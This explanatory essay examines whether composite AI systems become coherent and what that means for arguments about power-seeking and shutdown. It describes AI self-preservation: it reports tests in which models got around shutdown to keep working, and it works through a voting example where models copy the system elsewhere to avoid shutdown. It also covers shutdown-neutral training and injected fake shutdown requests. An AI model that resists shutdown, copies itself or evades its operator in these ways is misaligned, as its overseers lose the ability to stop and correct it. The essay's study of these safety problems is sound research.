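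The company that built one team of AI agents reports that the team caught over 90 percent of errors before they reached users. The company's evaluation covered 522 sessions of real work, and the checks added 38.6 percent in overhead. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues put faulty agents into teams with three different structures. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two structures.

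A critic's veto sends the work back for another attempt, unlike a veto over a pizza order. The members also have unequal power and don't need to compensate one another for giving way, because the owner has already decided whose objection counts. If a veto blocks too much good work, the owner loses time and money and can rewrite the critic's role. Pressure therefore falls mainly on the program that coordinates the agents.

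"Coherence" here means that the parts form a unified whole whose output every critic accepts. This is closest to the view that the whole becomes orderly without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. But the reported results concern errors, and a team could catch most of its errors and still choose inconsistently between two acceptable plans. To test for this, researchers could give the whole team and each of its members the same sets of choices, and compare how often each one's choices form a cycle or expose it to a Dutch book.

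### Agents with different owners

When agents with different owners trade, nobody is responsible for the overall result. An owner whose agent loses money can replace or retrain it, but has neither the reason nor the power to correct a rival's agent. This case most clearly supports the view that only the individual agents become coherent.

Owners already have some ways to make such corrections. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a nearly neutral attitude to risk and a cautious one, and its later choices closely matched both targets. Without such training, all twelve of their models were averse to risk, but the strength of the aversion varied almost fourfold. If two owners let different models choose their investments, the agents may therefore trade because of differences neither owner intended. The trades the market accepts would then depend on which agent holds the wealth, as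 in Alice and Bob's market.

Several owners may use copies of the same model. An outsider who finds a Dutch book against one copy could try it on all of them, and each owner would see only a small part of the total loss.

Contracts that execute automatically could stop AI agents from breaking promises, but they would not reveal what each owner is willing to pay, so some deals could still fail as the bicycle sale did. None of the consistency tests above involves agents trading for different owners. A direct test would be to give such agents the two offers that Alice and Bob refused, with and without the ability to make binding agreements, and count how often they collect the extra peppers.

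## What this means for arguments about AI risk

Coherence matters to people who worry about AI because it seems to let them predict what a powerful system will do before they know what it wants. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that some aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any other goal, so AI systems with very different goals will share them. This idea later became known as instrumental convergence. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the link to coherence. He argued in 2015 that optimization weeds out agents that suffer sure losses, so any sufficiently optimized agent will look like an expected-utility maximizer. Together with the account of the wider argument in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, this gives four premises:

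1. Training and competition remove systems that others can exploit, so a capable AI avoids exploitation.
2. A system that avoids exploitation maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
3. For most utility functions, a maximizer does better with more resources and can do nothing once it is off, so it seeks resources and resists shutdown.
4. Developers can't be confident before release that they have trained this tendency out, and a superhuman AI that seeks power endangers humanity.

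Tarsney assumes the second premise but doubts Yudkowsky's argument for it, citing criticism by Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales. Tarsney's own results concern the third premise.

### Whether a maximizer would seek power

Tarsney counts one position as giving an agent more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something else as well. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function, drawn without favoring any outcome, will choose the more powerful position more than half the time. Survival usually counts as more power, because a living agent can act or do nothing, while a dead one can only do nothing.

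Most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed in the first position and has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one of the four has a 1/3 chance in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. We can't tell which position an agent would choose without knowing its goals.

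Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less useful in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky. A market of AI agents with different owners is closer to the second case, at least at first.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals at once. Survival may help with one of them, but a catastrophe would set back many, so the agent might accept shutdown to prevent it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that even if agents avoid shutdown to keep their options open, catastrophe follows only if they also regard disempowering humanity as a necessary means.

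### Four versions of the argument

The argument comes out differently for each of the four answers about composite systems.

| What exploitation pressure produces | Who avoids exploitation | Who maximizes expected utility | Who has reason to seek resources and resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent members only | Members and whole | Members | Each member, and the whole where no member objects |
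| A coherent whole | Whole | Whole | The whole, for a goal its members bargained over |
| An orderly whole | Whole, if it keeps to its plans | Members at most | The whole, where its members' plan calls for it |
| An exploitable whole | Members | Members | Each member, and whoever sets the agenda |

Every trader in a market has a reason to get richer, whatever it wants to buy. The market itself has no utility function over goods, so the second premise is false of it, and the argument doesn't show that the market seeks anything. But the market will still accept a truckload of free peppers from an outsider, because some trader gains and none loses.

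If contracts make the whole system coherent, the first three premises can all be true of the whole, but its goal may not be the goal of any member. For example, David and John's full contract ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is neither David's ranking nor John's. The second premise may also be false of the members. The two traders with a shared pool did best by following a rule that no expected-utility maximizer would follow with her own money.

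A couple whose bargaining weights shift is orderly but has no fixed utility function. It still has a reason to want more money, because a larger budget lets it give both spouses more, whatever the weights are. If Ngo is right that every agent is a coalition of smaller agents, the second premise may be false of both the whole agent and its members, but this reason to want more money still applies.

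The first premise is false for the three housemates as a group. Such a group tends to lose resources to others, which limits the danger it poses by itself. But an AI that set the agenda could use the group's money and votes for its own ends, and the original argument would apply to that AI.

The argument therefore depends less on its second premise than it appears to. A system can have a reason to gather resources without having a single utility function, if more resources would give its members more of what they want. Showing that a composite system is incoherent undermines one argument for the conclusion, but not this one.

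### Two mistakes about wholes and parts

Even if each model in a system is coherent, the system as a whole may not have a goal. For example, three models might run a service together and decide by majority vote how to respond when the operator asks them to stop.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Shut down | Keep running | Copy the system elsewhere |
| Model 2 | Keep running | Copy the system elsewhere | Shut down |
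| Model 3 | Copy the system elsewhere | Shut down | Keep running |

A majority of an AI system's parts may prefer shutting down to running, while other majorities prefer running to copying and copying to shutting down. The group then has no ranking of the three options, so it makes no sense to ask whether it wants to survive.

Conversely, a system with no single goal isn't necessarily safe. If the models vote first on whether to shut down or keep running, shutting down wins. If Model 3 then proposes copying the system elsewhere instead, that wins too, although two of the three models prefer running in place to being copied. If the models expect the second vote, Models 1 and 2 will vote to keep running, because a vote for shutdown would only lead to copying. The operator doesn't get a shutdown in either case, even though it is Model 1's first choice.

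Vetoes don't solve this problem, because they protect only those who have them. Suppose Carol has a garden next to Alice and Bob's market but doesn't trade there. If Alice and Bob can take her peppers and share them without losing anything, neither has a selfish reason to object. Ordinary trade can also shut people out. If AI traders can earn $3 from a unit of electricity, households can pay at most $1 for it, and the supply can't grow, the traders will buy all of it, even if none of them wants the households to go without.

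A coherent model can also seek power within a composite system that, as a whole, pursues nothing consistently. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody gains by taking it from the others. Once the friends want different things and stop deferring, one person's power comes partly at another's expense. Members of a composite system often want different things, so each may have a reason to acquire a veto or control of the agenda.

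### What it would take to accept shutdown

Some models have already resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. These results suggest that the models were trying to finish an assigned task, and are weak evidence for a general drive to survive.

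The theoretical problem is harder to fix with clearer instructions. An agent with complete preferences must rank a short life against a long one. If it prefers the long life, it has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it prefers the short one, it has a reason to cause its own shutdown. It has neither reason only if it values the two exactly equally, and then any small improvement to either would make it prefer that one. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the theorems predicting shutdown resistance all assume complete preferences.

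Thornley proposes giving up that assumption. He would train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one way the agent's run could go, up to the point when it shuts down. Suppose an agent is writing a policy memo that will score 6 or 7 if the agent shuts down at the usual time, and 8 or 10 if it shuts down later. Under POST, it always chooses the 7 over the 6 and the 10 over the 8, but it chooses at random between a short trajectory with a 7 and a long one with a 10. It still chooses at random if the 10 is raised to an 11. No utility function fits this pattern, just as none fitted the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

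In realistic situations, an agent can rarely choose its lifespan outright, but it may be able to change the odds. Thornley shows that POST, together with some further conditions, makes an agent choose option X over option Y, where both allow the same set L of possible lifespans, whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Both sums run over the lifespans l in L, and u(X | l) is the utility the agent expects from X given lifespan l. An ordinary maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that lifespan, which may depend on whether the agent chooses X or Y. The formula leaves those probabilities out, so the agent acts as if it couldn't influence when it shuts down.

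For example, suppose an agent is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60 percent chance of being shut down early, which would give the draft a score of 4, and a 40 percent chance of being shut down late, which would give it a 9. The agent could use some of its time to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30 percent, but the draft would then score 3 if the shutdown came early and 8 if it came late. An ordinary maximizer would do this, because it raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5. Thornley's agent compares the unweighted sums, 4 + 9 = 13 and 3 + 8 = 11, so it does not try to change the odds.

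### Whether the gaps would last

This protection lasts only as long as the agent's preferences stay incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Why Not Subagents?* partly because Thornley had submitted his idea to an AI safety contest. They argued that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to sign contracts or modify itself until its preferences are complete. They concluded that incomplete preferences can't make an AI safe to shut down unless someone finds a way around this argument.

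The memo shows how this could happen. The agent could adopt a preference for a long life with a 10 over a short life with a 6, and another for a short life with a 7 over that same long life. If it balances how often each preference applies, its chance of a long life stays the same and some of the 6s become 7s, which is an improvement by its original standards. But it now has a reason to delay its shutdown whenever it faces a short life with a 6.

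Thornley replies, as he did about pizza, that an agent that plans ahead can collect such gains while keeping the gaps in its preferences. In a discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, he agreed that an agent that accepts shutdown in the desired way will show incomplete preferences in its choices, and he was optimistic that these could last. A reply in the same discussion distinguished the preferences an agent reveals from those used in its decision rule. Designers have some choice over the rule, so they may be able to choose one that keeps the gaps.

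Another worry is that an agent that plans ahead might pick a lifespan at random and stick to its plan, so that half the time it picks the long life and blocks the off switch. Thornley answers that a competent agent never considers any lifespan impossible, so it chooses between gambles over the same lifespans, as in the speech example, and will not give anything up to change the odds. He thinks resisting shutdown nearly always means giving something up, if only time or computing power. It might not if, for example, the best site for a factory happened to be on top of the off switch, so he recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

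### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train POST into simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. An agent plays the same grid many times and can press a button to extend its life. Its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same lifespan as in this one, k is the number of lifespans available, and m is the most the agent could collect in the chosen lifespan. With λ = 0.9 and two lifespans, repeating the first run's choice in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a lifespan at random and then collect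 as much as it can.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks this way and tested them on new grids. Ordinary agents chose the same lifespan every time in a given grid, while the POST-trained agents varied their choice. The POST-trained agents collected 74 percent of the coins available in the lifespan they chose, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

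A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also trains two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on choices like the memo. A separate test uses 500 choices like the speech, where influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each lifespan.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
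| Qwen after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The models' training included no choices of this kind, so this is evidence that the behavior generalizes. The generalization is incomplete, since a fully neutral agent would never influence shutdown here. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for every lifespan. The models were picking options from a list, and nobody tested whether their neutrality would persist after further training for performance.

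Further training may be the most serious threat, because neutrality makes agents forgo gains. Thorstad describes a grid where pressing the button adds three steps to a two-step life and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent presses it every time, while a POST-trained agent presses it half the time and would do so however many coins the longer life offered. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, because it compares an agent only with others of the same lifespan. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but no experiment has tested this yet.

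In the speech example, neutrality lowers the average score by half a point. A developer who trained only for the average score would reward the agent for influencing its shutdown, and might unintentionally fill the gaps in its preferences. The developer would have to keep rewarding neutrality to preserve those gaps.

A team of models raises a problem that POST doesn't address, because each member has its own lifespan. Suppose a planning model is neutral about when it shuts down. Among the futures in which it stops at noon, it may still prefer those in which the other models keep working until the memo is finished, so it could spend the morning making sure nobody stops them. Thornley considers a similar case, in which an agent builds new agents. He replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that building a different kind of agent would require a training process that people could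 notice. But a team may already include models from several developers, and some of them may never have had POST training.

### Models, rules and conduct

The four answers suggest different places to look for danger. If only the members become coherent, safety researchers should examine each model's goals and what its owner rewards it for. A model that values influence for its own sake is a warning sign even if its team achieves little. But harmless goals in every model would not be enough to make the team safe, since the traders who bought up the electricity had no hostile aims.

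If the combined system becomes coherent, its members' goals may be a poor guide to what it pursues, as David's and John's separate rankings were. Researchers would learn more by giving the system many choices and working out its goals from what it chooses.

For an orderly or exploitable whole, more attention should go to the rules that determine who can propose a vote, who has a veto, and what changes each member's bargaining weight. In the shutdown vote, the operator could get the desired result without retraining any model, by making the first vote a choice between shutting down and running and forbidding any further vote once shutdown has won. Models 1 and 3 will then shut the system down.

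Nobody yet knows which answer fits most AI systems, so it is worth testing their behavior too. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any recorded AI work session into a shutdown test by inserting a request to stop. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B ranged from 0.9 percent on the first set to 11.7 percent on the second. In most failures on the two task sets, the model issued its next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

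The program around the model made a large difference. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on the second set rose from 0 to 23 percent. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the models read while working, again without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one. Someone who examined only the model could miss such differences. These tests covered one model at a time, but the same method could be used to test whether a whole team stops when its operator tells it to, including any members that never saw the request.
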